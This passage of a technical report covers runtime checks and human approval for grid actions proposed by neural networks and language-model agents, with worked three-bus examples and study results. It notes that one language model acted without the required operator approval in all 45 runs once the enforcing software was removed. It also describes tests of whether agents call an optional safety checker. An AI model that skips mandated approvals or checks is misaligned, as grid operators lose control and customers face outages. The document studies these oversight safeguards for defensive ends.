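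This guarantees that the calculation reaches an answer, but it doesn't limit the error in that answer. The network's errors carry over into it, and the researchers measured them only on test cases. For most of the selected outages, the errors were close to those for the intact grid, but they were larger for some of the lines to which the network responds most strongly. The method was also only modestly faster, taking 0.22 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor, compared with 0.26 for the fastest conventional AC method on an ordinary processor.

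A general-purpose solver may eventually help with the AC equations. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends bound propagation from neural networks to optimisation problems with many nonlinear constraints. Its solver runs on a graphics processor and works on thousands of parts of a problem at once. It solved 421 of 505 benchmark problems within three minutes each, more than any of the six established solvers in the comparison. The 421 include 16 problems that none of the six could solve with a proof, all of which contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. The AC equations also contain trigonometric terms when engineers write them with voltage angles.

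However, Zhou and colleagues say that their approach is better suited to problems with a small or moderate number of variables than to large structured problems. A transmission grid with hundreds of buses is a large structured problem, and a proof about a surrogate would also have to include the neural network. The solver also doesn't allow whole-number variables, so it can't directly represent decisions to switch lines on or off.

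## Checking each recommendation before it is carried out

Checking one proposed action against the current state of the grid is much easier than proving a property of a model for a whole range of inputs that developers choose in advance. Conventional power-flow software can usually do the check in a fraction of a second, whether the proposal came from a surrogate, a reinforcement-learning controller or a language model. The result can still be wrong if the measurements or network records the software uses are inaccurate.

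### The steps of a check

A full check has six steps:

1. Software validates the command. It confirms that the type of action is permitted, that the equipment exists and that the values are in range.
2. It takes a fresh state estimate and tests whether the estimate is good enough to use.
3. It applies the action to a copy of the estimate and runs an AC power flow.
4. It repeats the power flow for each outage on the operator's list.
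5. It compares every flow and voltage with its limit, less a margin for error.
6. It releases the action, repairs it, or rejects it and uses the fallback.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built the first step into an assistant that works with a computer model of the Greek transmission network. The language model can request nine tools. Separate software rejects requests for any other tool and malformed requests, such as one with an impossible date. Three of the tools also need an operator's approval, given as a single-use code tied to the exact tool and values. The code expires after five minutes by default, so an agent can't save it for later.

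The software enforced these rules in all 1,416 test runs with four language models, and added 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request. When the researchers removed the software, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. None of the nine tools operates grid equipment, and the three that need approval are an outage simulation and two forecasting jobs. The study therefore shows that software can restrict what a language model does, but it doesn't test whether the resulting actions are safe for a grid.

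The second step matters because the grid can change after an estimate is made. Suppose line A-B of the three-bus network has just opened, but the estimate still shows it in service. For a dispatch of 85 MW from A and 65 MW from B, the software would predict 78 MW on line A-C, but the line would carry 85 MW. North American rules require operators to assess the grid at least once every 30 minutes, according to *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), a guide from NERC, the continent's reliability body. That interval is meant for monitoring, and a check before an action needs a more recent estimate.

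NERC lists signs of a poor estimate, including a long time since the last solution, abnormal voltages and a large mismatch between the power entering and leaving a bus. Control rooms can also test how well the measurements fit the network model. If z<sub>i</sub> is a measurement, the z with a hat is the value that the estimate implies for it, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the measurement's typical error, the test adds up

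$$J = \sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - \hat{z}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

An unusually large J means some measurement or record is wrong. A normal J is weaker evidence that they are all correct, because a small error can often be offset by changes in the estimated values of unmeasured quantities, such as individual loads.

The check in the assistant for the Greek network can go wrong at this point. The assistant sensibly never replaces a missing measurement with zero, but the published version divides the measured total load equally among all load points before it runs the power flow. Loads on a real grid differ in size, so the calculated line flows could be far from the actual ones.

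In the third and fourth steps, the software calculates the flow F on each line and the voltage V at each bus, first for the intact grid (k = 0) and then for each outage k. The action passes if

$$F^{(k)} \le (1-m)\,F^{max,(k)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V^{min} + \delta \le V^{(k)} \le V^{max} - \delta$$

for every line, bus and outage. Here m and δ are the margins. The flow limit is the normal rating for the intact grid and, in this version of the check, the emergency rating after an outage. At 0.26 milliseconds per case, the speed that Rahman and colleagues reported for a conventional AC method, 1,000 outages would take about a quarter of a second, though larger grids need longer for each case.

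If the power flow calculation for an action doesn't converge, the action has not passed the check. Mylonas and colleagues report such a result as unavailable. Software that only counts violations could otherwise return zero violations for a calculation that never finished.

### The outage check on the three-bus network

The cheapest dispatch for the intact three-bus network, 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B, passes the check at the normal rating. If line A-B fails, line A-C has to carry all 90 MW of A's output, which exceeds its emergency rating of 85 MW.

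| Output at A (MW) | Output at B (MW) | Flow A-C, intact (MW) | Flow A-C, A-B lost (MW) | Cost (euros per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 80 | 90, over the emergency rating | 4,800 |
| 85 | 65 | 78.3 | 85 | 4,950 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 5,250 |

The secure dispatch takes 85 MW from A and costs 150 euros an hour more. If every hour of the year were like this, the extra cost would be about 1.3 million euros, for protection against an outage that may never happen. Under the heating assumptions used earlier, the line would settle at about 98 °C with 85 MW from A, just below its emergency limit of 100 °C. With 90 MW, it would exceed the limit after about 15 minutes.

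The operator still has to act after the outage, because 85 MW exceeds the line's normal rating. Lowering A's output by 5 MW and raising B's by the same amount brings the flow back to 80 MW.

No dispatch can protect against the other two outages, because if A-C or B-C fails, the remaining line to C has to carry the whole 150 MW. In the example, automatic load shedding handles these two cases by disconnecting customers as soon as it detects the outage. If B-C fails, it has to disconnect 65 MW to bring A-C down to its emergency rating. Nobody could do this by hand in the minute or so before the line overheats.

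The check must therefore also confirm that the load-shedding scheme is working. NERC's definition of a real-time assessment includes the status of such schemes and of protection equipment. If technicians have switched the scheme off for maintenance, the dispatch of 85 and 65 MW is no longer secure, even though the calculated flows have not changed.

### Repairing a rejected action

Software can sometimes turn a rejected action into a permitted one. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) describes a simple way to do this in a simulated local energy market on a 33-bus network. When the power that customers want to feed in would break a voltage or line limit, the software scales all the injections back by the same factor. It uses bisection (binary search) to find the smallest reduction that passes an AC power flow check.

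On the three-bus network, the software could use bisection to search between the rejected 90 MW from A and 75 MW, which is already known to pass. The halfway point, 82.5 MW, passes. The next, 86.25 MW, fails, and 84.4 MW passes. A few more steps bring the answer close to 85 MW. The software has to run the whole outage check at every step, because a repair that fixes one limit can break another.

A repaired action is a new action, so if an operator has approved 90 and 60 MW, the software shouldn't send 85 and 65 without asking again. Repair also works only if some version of the action is safe. If the grid is already outside its limits, scaling the action back to nothing leaves the violation in place.

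### Why a simple checker can supervise a complex controller

A checker doesn't have to be as good as the controller it supervises. Sha (2008) illustrates this in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proven correct, while the other is fast but too complicated to prove correct. A third program prevents the fast one from adding, changing or deleting items, and can easily check that the finished list is in order. The system runs the fast program first and uses its answer if it arrives in time and passes the check. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

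Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. One version, the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller, a simple trusted one and a switch between them. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its backup uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the backup can handle.

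Checking a dispatch is also much easier than finding one, because a check only has to calculate power flows, not search for the lowest cost. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that verifying such a checker gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the work when the controller changes. This is useful for learned systems, which developers may retrain every few weeks.

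The checker also doesn't need to identify why the controller made a mistake. For example, in 2016 an F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

Sha sets three conditions for the simple part: faults in the complex part must not corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must work correctly despite those faults. A grid agent that can edit line ratings, as in AgentiGrid, could break the first condition, so the checker should read the ratings from a source the agent can't write to.

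### Choosing a fallback

A fallback has to be safe in any conditions where the operator might need it. On the three-bus network, a simple fallback is to split the load equally between the two generators. Under the DC equations, line A-C then carries half the load, with or without A-B in service, so it stays within its normal rating for any load up to 160 MW. At 150 MW, the equal split costs 5,250 euros an hour, 300 more than the secure dispatch. If the check rejected one recommendation in ten, the fallback would add 30 euros an hour on average.

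This rule is safe only for a stated range of both active and reactive load. In the earlier case with 100 megavars of reactive load at C, the equal split left the voltage there at 0.944 pu and overloaded A-C. Doing nothing is not always safe either, as with the power shutoffs described earlier.

A grid can also be within its limits now but unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed but can't stop in time. Suppose line A-B has failed and A-C carries 85 MW, which its emergency rating allows for 15 minutes. If A can lower its output by 1 MW a minute, the flow returns to 80 MW in five minutes. At 0.2 MW a minute, this takes 25 minutes, so the dispatch was not safe even though the flow was within the emergency rating.

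A barrier certificate can prove that a fallback works over time. It is a mathematical function showing that if the fallback controller takes over while the system is within a certain set of states, the system will never leave the permitted region. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) use such a certificate to calculate when control must switch from a neural network to the fallback. They tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid, and report that it ensured safety without switching too cautiously.

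Proving in advance that a fallback is safe is difficult for large systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this proof. Their case studies involve robots and aircraft. A control room could do the same by running the outage check on the fallback in every cycle, before the fallback is needed.

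The check itself can also fail. Between October 2013 and April 2019, North American operators voluntarily reported 521 events involving their energy management systems, the control-room software that includes state estimation and contingency analysis. NERC has analyzed these events and the risks of losing the systems' functions. If the check is unavailable, the safe rule is to treat the recommendation as rejected. Similarly, the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) would let a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety conditions hold. When the check fails, the fallback can't depend on the same software, which is a good reason to keep it simple.

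### How a correct calculation can approve an unsafe action

A check can follow every step and still approve a violation, because a record is wrong. Suppose a solar plant on a distribution line asks to export an extra 0.5 pu of active power. The voltage at its connection is 1.042 pu, and the limit is 1.05. When voltage is close to 1 pu and the plant exports no reactive power, the extra power raises the voltage by roughly the resistance R times the added power:

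$$V_{after} \approx V_{before} + R\,\Delta P$$

The network records give a resistance of 0.0125 pu. The check predicts a voltage of 1.042 + 0.0125 × 0.5 ≈ 1.048 pu and releases the action. But the true resistance is 0.020 pu, perhaps because the cable is longer than the records show. The voltage reaches 1.042 + 0.020 × 0.5 = 1.052 pu, which breaks the limit.

According to the records, the plant could have added up to 0.64 pu, but the real grid had room for only 0.4. A better solver wouldn't catch this error, and neither would a second check that used the same records. If the recommending system also used those records, its agreement with the checker would be no evidence that the action is safe.

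If a margin required the predicted voltage to stay below 1.045 pu, the software would have rejected this request. It would also reject the same request on a line whose recorded resistance is correct, even though the voltage there would reach only 1.048 pu.

### TwinGridShield and errors in loads and ratings

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measures how often a check approves unsafe actions when its data are wrong. The check uses DC power flow on a 14-bus grid and tests one action at a time. An action can change a generator's output, open a line or disconnect some load. The check rejects any action that would overload a line, break a generator limit, disconnect too much load or cut off part of the grid, and then gives the operator a list of the limits the action would have broken.

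Rafy generated the proposals with a random source rather than a language model, and set it to choose unsafe actions often. Of 1,000 proposals, 461 were unsafe. Software that only validated the format of commands would have released all 461. TwinGridShield released none of them, and it didn't block any safe action.

This result was certain in advance if the software worked as designed, because Rafy used the same DC model, loads and ratings to decide which actions were unsafe. The formal guarantee assumes that every command goes through the check, that the equipment obeys only released commands, and that the model predicts the grid exactly. Engineers can enforce the first two assumptions, but the third doesn't hold on a real grid.

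Rafy then changed the simulated grid without updating the data that the check used. In one set of tests, the actual load at each bus differed randomly from the value in that data. In another, every line's true rating was lower than the recorded one. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the check approved.

| Largest load error, or overstatement of ratings | Unsafe actions approved, load errors | Unsafe actions approved, rating errors |
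|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors did less harm than rating errors because they differed from bus to bus and partly cancelled in the line flows, while the rating errors all went in the same direction. On the three-bus network, if the true rating of line A-C were 20% below its recorded rating, the line could carry only 64 MW. An output of 90 MW from A would still pass the intact-grid check and put 80 MW on the line. Lowering every recorded rating by 20% would prevent the overload, but when the records are right, this 16 MW margin would cost 1,440 euros an hour.

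The percentages are specific to this test. The standard 14-bus grid has no suitable line ratings, so Rafy set each one at 1.35 times the line's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. The tests with a 20% rating error exclude the 159 of the 1,000 cases in which the grid was already outside its true limits before the action. On a real grid, the check would have missed those overloads too.

### Independent meters and a trial step

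Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested whether extra measurements can reveal errors that a check shares with the system it supervises. The study used a simulated 123-bus distribution network with 26 solar installations. One model stood in for the real grid, and the check used a second model built from records. Each case was a request from two to five installations to raise their output, and the check assessed whether every voltage would stay within its limits.

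Xia placed the requests close to the upper voltage limit of 1.05 pu. The safe ones would have brought the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495 pu, and the unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065 pu. When the records were correct, an AC power-flow check combined with tests for bad data approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones.

Errors in the records made the check much less reliable. Distribution lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and a small solar installation may connect to only one. If the records list the wrong phase, the software assigns the extra power to the wrong wire. With this error, the check approved 42% of unsafe requests. When the impedance of a line (its resistance and reactance together) was 60% higher than recorded, the check approved 24% of unsafe requests.

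Xia added two safeguards. First, the check reads the present voltage from four smart meters near the places where the action should raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to each reading:

$$V_{meter} + \Delta V_{predicted} \le 1.05$$

Second, the operator carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial, and the software compares the measured rise with the prediction. If the two differ too much, the software rejects the rest and refers it to a person.

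The table compares these safeguards with fixed margins. The last two columns cover cases where a solar installation's automatic voltage control was off but recorded as on, and where a voltage regulator's setting was one step higher than reported.

| Check | Safe requests rejected, correct records | Unsafe approved, wrong phase | Unsafe approved, wrong impedance | Unsafe approved, voltage control off | Unsafe approved, wrong regulator setting |
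|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC check with bad-data tests | 3% | 42% | 24% | 12% | 14% |
| With a 0.5% voltage margin | 51% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a 1% voltage margin | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With meter readings | 21% | 28% | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| With a trial step | 3% | 21% | 23% | 12% | 14% |
| With both | 22% | 12% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

In the resistance example, a meter reading alone would not help, because the present voltage of 1.042 pu is correct and only the predicted rise is wrong. In Xia's tests, however, meter readings halved the unsafe approvals under impedance errors, while a trial step alone hardly reduced them. One reason is that a wrong impedance also distorts the state estimate, so the check can start from the wrong voltage as well as predict the wrong rise.

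The size of the trial matters because meter readings contain errors. In the resistance example, a trial of half the request is 0.25 pu. According to the records, this should raise the voltage by 0.003 pu, but it actually raises it by 0.005 pu. With a quarter of the request, the gap between the expected and actual rise is only 0.0009 pu. Each reading from Xia's meters has a random error of about 0.001 pu, so a single meter could easily miss a gap that small. Most of the unsafe requests that still got through under phase errors had passed only a quarter-size trial.

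Wrong phase labels were also hard to detect because the same records assign both solar installations and meters to phases, so one mistake can affect both the prediction and the choice of reading to compare with it. The meters provide independent evidence of voltage, but not of which wire they measure. Someone who deliberately falsified shared data could exploit the same weakness.

Larger mistakes were easier to catch. When the records showed the wrong position for a switch, the bad-data tests prevented every unsafe approval, but the check also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the records.

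### Margins against availability

A low rate of unsafe approvals means little without the rate of rejected safe requests, because a check that rejects everything never approves an unsafe action. In Xia's tests, a 1% voltage margin prevented every unsafe approval under record errors, but the check never granted a request from the solar installations. Combining meters with a trial step led to the rejection of 22% of safe requests when the records were correct and 30% when they contained phase errors. Xia regards the rejections under phase errors as correct referrals to an operator, since the records were wrong.

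A fixed margin compares better with the combined safeguards than it may appear from these figures. Under impedance errors, the 0.5% margin blocked every unsafe request, while the combined safeguards approved 10% of them. Under phase errors, it did almost as well as the combined safeguards. It rejected many safe requests mostly because every safe request in the test was within about 1% of the limit. Suppose only one in ten safe requests on a real network is that close, and the check accepts all the others. A 0.5% margin would then reject about 5% of all safe requests, and the combined safeguards about 2%.

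Adding meters can make the check reject more safe requests. The combined check rejected 11% of safe requests with one meter and 37% with sixteen, because each additional reading is another chance for a meter error to push the result above the limit. More accurate meters reduce these rejections. In the version with readings but no trial, reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered the share of safe requests rejected from 36% to 9%.

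Xia suggests using the extra safeguards only when the predicted voltage is close to the limit. Reading the meters takes minutes, which is acceptable when deciding whether a solar plant can export more, but not when an overload needs a quick response. The trial step also changes the live grid, and in 0.1% of the tests with phase errors it pushed a voltage over the limit.

### When language-model agents can use the checker

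Xia also tested whether agents would use the checker if they had a choice. Two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, handled requests to raise solar output. In one version, calling the checker was optional. In the other, the grid carried out only actions the checker had approved, using the exact values it had approved.

Haiku called the optional checker in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. With correct records, neither model caused a violation on any of 62 unsafe requests, whether the checker was optional or compulsory. When the records had phase errors and the checker was optional, 9 of Haiku's 50 unsafe requests and 10 of Sonnet's 50 ended in a violation. With the compulsory checker, 11 of Haiku's and 13 of Sonnet's did, an increase that could be due to chance.

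Making the checker compulsory didn't help these agents because they had already requested checks for almost all the actions that caused the remaining violations, and the checker had wrongly approved them. Trial size again made a large difference. After a quarter-size trial, 44 of the 135 actions that the checker approved were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size trial.

Compulsory checking still matters for a system that doesn't check voluntarily. Xia tested a simple script that relied on the state estimate and never called the checker. Under phase errors, the script caused violations on 18 of 50 unsafe requests when checking was optional and on none when it was compulsory. With compulsory checking, it also carried out no safe requests, because it never requested the necessary approval. The two language models released 5 and 2 percentage points less of the safe solar output when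 checking was compulsory, differences that could be due to chance.

The experiment used one family of models, one network and tools that Xia had designed. An agent might skip the check more often if it were under time pressure or had to call a slower checker.

### What a steady-state check leaves out

A power flow describes the grid after it has settled. It does not cover the preceding seconds, when generators can fall out of step with one another or a voltage swing can disconnect equipment. The Iberian blackout of 2025 developed in less than a minute. NERC lists voltage-stability and transient-stability analysis as separate tools for this reason, and notes that operators can base them on studies made in advance. Engineers can turn those studies into simpler limits, such as a maximum total flow on a group of lines, and add these limits to the check. A recommendation outside the conditions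 studied needs a new study.

Protection settings can also be stricter than ratings. Suppose line A-C had an emergency rating of 95 MW but a relay that opens it at 88 MW. The dispatch of 90 and 60 MW would pass the outage check. If A-B then failed, A-C would carry all 90 MW and the relay would open it, disconnecting A from the network. Generator B would have to raise its output from 60 to 150 MW at once, which few power plants can do. The software should therefore check each flow against the relay setting or the rating, whichever is lower. Impedance relays, which also respond to voltage, need a separate calculation.

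The order of actions can matter even when the final state is safe. Suppose a system recommends opening line A-B for maintenance and lowering A's output from 90 to 80 MW. After both changes, A-C carries 80 MW, within its normal rating. But if the line opens before the generator's output drops, A-C carries 90 MW until the generator responds. Lowering the output first keeps the flow from exceeding 80 MW. The software must check each intermediate state and release the second action only after measurements confirm the first.

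Actions that are each safe alone can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose two solar plants share a connection where the voltage is 1.042 pu and the resistance is correctly recorded as 0.0125 pu. Each submits a request to add 0.4 pu. Either request alone would raise the voltage to a safe 1.047 pu, but both together would raise it to an unsafe 1.052 pu. If the software checks them at the same time against the same state estimate, it approves both. To prevent this, it can check requests one at a time and include in each check every approved action that has not yet taken effect. Rafy's tests couldn't reveal this kind of error because they checked single actions on separate snapshots of the grid.

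## What operators do with recommendations

An automated check can approve an unsafe action if it relies on incorrect network records. In most proposed systems, a control-room operator must then also approve the action. This second approval adds protection if the operator has enough time, recent practice and some information that the software lacks, but otherwise it mostly adds delay.

### How operators decide

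The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, a National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) report by Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024). The report divides an operator's decision into eight steps. The first five run from collecting measurements to simulating possible remedies. In the last three, the operator weighs the options, acts and checks the result.

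A recommending system can carry out the first five steps and present only the result. This saves time, but operators also use those steps to learn which line is the problem and what would make it worse. If they start at step six, they have to get that knowledge from the display.

### What an operator needs to see

Suppose the generators on the three-bus network each produce 75 MW, and a system recommends the cheaper dispatch of 90 MW from A and 60 MW from B. If the screen shows only the new outputs and a saving of 450 euros an hour, the operator has no reason to refuse. The table shows a fuller display, calculated on the assumption that the load at C draws no reactive power and both generators hold their voltage at 1 pu.

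| Information | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | A from 75 to 90 MW, B from 75 to 60 MW, saving 450 euros an hour |
| Limit that binds | Line A-C at 80 MW, normal rating 80 MW |
| Voltage at C | 0.997 pu, limits 0.95 and 1.05 pu |
| Loss of line A-B | A-C at 90 MW, over its emergency rating of 85 MW |
| Loss of A-C or B-C | Needs automatic load shedding; the scheme is in service |
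| Data | State estimate 40 seconds old, no bad-data warning |
| Alternative | 85 MW from A and 65 MW from B, saving 300 euros an hour, secure if A-B fails |

With this display, the operator can see that the extra 150 euros an hour comes from giving up protection against the loss of A-B. The alternative matters because operators can reject a proposal more easily when they have a better one. The display should also list any outages the software has not tested, because the operator may otherwise assume that they caused no violations.

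Data quality needs its own line because a power flow calculated from a wrong record looks the same as any other. Choi and colleagues give the example of a power line whose meter reads 58 MW while the network model shows the circuit breakers connecting it as open, so one of the two must be wrong. An operator who sees the conflict can call the substation before acting.

Explanations of the model's reasoning are less useful than these figures. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining its outputs, and lists several techniques that might help. One of them, SHAP, calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. It might correctly show that the load at C was the main reason for choosing 90 MW from A, but the operator wouldn't learn from this that losing A-B would overload A-C. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how a different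 input would change the output, comes closer to showing the problem. For example, it could show that the system would have chosen 85 MW if it had considered the loss of A-B.

More information also takes longer to read. Choi and colleagues report that operators already watch an average of eight monitors each, besides the large wall displays. They propose a single screen that changes with the operator's question or the latest alarm and shows only what is relevant. This would save searching, but if the same software makes a recommendation and chooses the evidence for it, an error in choosing the evidence can hide an error in the recommendation. If the software misses the loss of A-B, for instance, it may also leave that outage off the screen. A few displays that the software cannot change would reduce this risk.

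### Why people approve bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation even though another display contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the system has not flagged it. Ordinary alarms can have the same effect. In 2003, after their alarm software failed, FirstEnergy's operators did not notice that their grid had lost N-1 security.

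The bias is hard to avoid because trusting a good system is usually right. Suppose a system sends operators a recommendation every five minutes, and one in a thousand would break a limit. The control room receives an unsafe recommendation about every three and a half days. If five operators share the work equally, each sees an unsafe one about every two and a half weeks, after approving roughly a thousand safe ones.

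Over a year, the system would make about 105,000 recommendations, of which 105 would be unsafe. About ten of the unsafe ones would still reach the grid if operators rejected 90% of them, and about 53 would if operators rejected only half. Operators would also mistakenly reject about 1,050 safe recommendations a year if their error rate on those were 1%. Even with the 90% detection rate, more than nine in ten of their rejections would then be mistaken. Operators who learn this from experience may stop rejecting recommendations.

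The automated check makes the operator's task harder in one respect, because it removes the violations that a power flow can reveal and leaves mostly those that look normal on the screen. In the earlier example of the solar plant with a wrongly recorded cable, an operator who read the software's voltage prediction would also have approved the request. To catch the error, the operator needs information from elsewhere, such as a new meter reading, a call from a repair crew or a memory of trouble on that cable.

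An operator's experience cannot replace a power flow calculation, as E.ON Netz's switching in 2006 showed. Operators are more useful for questioning the calculation's assumptions than for estimating its result.

**Loss of practice.** People who mostly approve a system's proposals get less practice at finding remedies themselves, but must still take over when the system fails. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a study by CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, cites the World Economic Forum's concern about over-reliance on technology in financial markets. CIGRE's working group warns that reduced oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. The grid is also changing. Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute observes that operators often have less experience with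 novel conditions than they used to, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article from the software vendor OATI.

**Time pressure.** During the Texas winter storm of 2021, transmission operators could have received more than 100,000 alarms a day, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. Choi and colleagues estimated these figures from the number of components in ERCOT's network, not from alarm logs. At that rate, more than one alarm arrives every second, which is too many for anyone to read. A system that groups alarms and suggests a cause would help most in such a storm. But that is also when operators have the least time to check its suggestion and when its training data contain the fewest similar cases.

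There is little evidence on how often operators using grid advisers make these errors. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has tested a method for planning load shedding. Like the earlier estimate for TenneT's GridOptions, the result describes the quality of the proposals but not how many bad ones an operator would reject.

Control rooms could measure this with the training simulators they have used since the 1970s. Instructors would mix faulty recommendations with good ones, then record which ones operators accept and how long they take to decide. But they would need many faulty cases. If operators rejected all 30 faulty recommendations in a test, their true rate of wrong acceptance could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Operators who expect faults may also be more alert than on an ordinary night shift. Operators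 can also use the simulators to keep their skills fresh, by regularly working through emergencies without the adviser.

### What operators use now

CIGRE's working group surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them system operators. It then chose five uses of machine learning for closer study, based on their maturity and the industry's interest. Only one of these, congestion management, consists mainly of choosing remedies. The others are renewable energy forecasting, dynamic security assessment, visual inspection, and an assistant for alarms and reports. *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from ISON, a group of system operators, still described work on automated decision support as research scoping. OATI, a vendor, reports that three deployments are moving from pilot to production, but it has an interest in presenting its field as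 mature.

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024), PJM's published account of its own trials, describes several projects that PJM abandoned even though the models worked. The table lists PJM's projects alongside other North American and European systems.

| System | What it produces | Who acts on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
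| ERCOT's forecasting tools | Forecasts of battery charge and large flexible loads | Staff | In use in 2025 |
| TenneT's GridOptions | Several possible remedies for congestion | Operator | In a control room |
| PJM's load-shedding method | How much load to disconnect, and which feeders | Operator, after verification | Tested, not in use in 2024 |
| PJM's outage-ticket classifier | Whether a ticket involves energising new equipment | Staff | Not put into production |
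| PJM's manual search | Answers from PJM's manuals and tariff | Staff | Pilot in 2024 |
| NREL's eGridGPT | Analyses and possible remedies | Operator | Research platform in 2024 |

Of PJM's projects, the load-shedding method is the most closely related to the problem of grid limits. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM told the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers before anything else failed, because another failure could cause a cascade. PJM's tools and procedures were designed for one outage and one overloaded element at a time, but 16 transmission elements were already out of service, and PJM had to consider ten further outages and several limits at once. The new method calculates how much load to shed to satisfy all the limits together, then uses machine learning to group feeders into alternative options for shedding it.

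The tests succeeded, but according to Walter and colleagues, PJM's staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a transmission owner. This is sensible because disconnecting customers is serious. But the method was developed because the problem was too complicated for the usual procedures, so an operator can't verify a plan with those alone. Verification would have to include a separate power flow for each outage. The operator could then choose among the alternative feeders, using knowledge that the software may lack, such as whether one of them supplies a hospital.

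PJM left the decision on outage tickets to people. Staff read the tickets to find out when new equipment will be energised, which is slow and prone to error. A learned classifier could have helped, but each transmission company's tickets needed different preparation, which made the process too complex and could have introduced bias.

PJM also found that human oversight takes staff time. One team built dashboards to flag unusual bids in a financial market, but only volunteers were available to watch them, and there was no procedure for responding to alerts. Another team built a model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids exceptionally well at some interfaces, but PJM ended the project because nobody had been assigned to evaluate and maintain the model. A control room that relies on human approval could fail in the same way if its staffing plan allows no time for it.

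PJM and ERCOT differ more in their ambitions for AI than in their current practice. Walter and colleagues see AI as a way to inform operators and automate routine tasks, and expect people to handle situations missing from the models' training data. ERCOT envisions language models recommending load shedding and other emergency actions. It also warns that such models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles, and considers them promising as supporting tools under expert oversight.

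NREL's eGridGPT shows what such support might look like. An operator could ask for a study of how the grid would behave in the seconds after a disturbance, and the software would write a short program to run it. If the results showed cascading outages, the software would run more power flows to look for a change in dispatch or switching. The proposed remedy would be tested on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, before the operator saw it. Choi and colleagues also suggest certifying AI systems, partly by having them pass the exam that human operators take. That exam tests knowledge of the rules, so it can't measure how often a system proposes an unsafe action on a live grid.

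### When many operators use AI

Human approval usually covers one action at a time, but problems can arise from the combined actions of many participants. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated this for the research organisation RAND in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They use "operators" to mean power producers and companies that manage groups of consumers, rather than control-room staff. Each operator tries to increase its own payoff, and all incur a penalty when generation and consumption don't match.

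At each step, the simulation picks one player at random and lets it change its output or consumption, unless a communication fault has cut it off. The player is most likely to choose the action with the highest payoff, but sometimes picks a worse one. The probability of action a is

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where u is the payoff and T controls how strongly the player favours the best action. Players with AI can choose from every possible action. Players without it can choose only actions close to their current one.

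A longer menu of actions gives the player more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each poor action is a thousandth as likely to be picked as the best one. The player then picks a poor action 0.4% of the time if the menu has four of them, and 9% of the time if it has a hundred. The mistakes can also be larger, because the full menu includes actions far from the current setting.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption, from one to twelve AI players of each type. With a few AI players, total welfare rose to a high level and stayed there. With more, welfare rose faster at first, but in more of the runs it then fell to a much lower level and did not recover. It is unclear how many AI players it takes for this change to begin, because the paper's text describes six of each type as stable but refers to a graph that is labelled elsewhere as the case with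 three.

In another test, the researchers restricted the AI players to actions close to their current ones. The runs no longer collapsed, but they settled at a lower level than runs with a few unrestricted AI players.

| Case | Total welfare at the end (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| A few AI players, full menu | About −15,000 |
| AI players limited to nearby actions | About −970,000 |
| Runs that collapsed | About −4,500,000 |

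Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited menu might work better. Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, fewer communication faults and more reliable choice of the best action) did not cause the same collapse.

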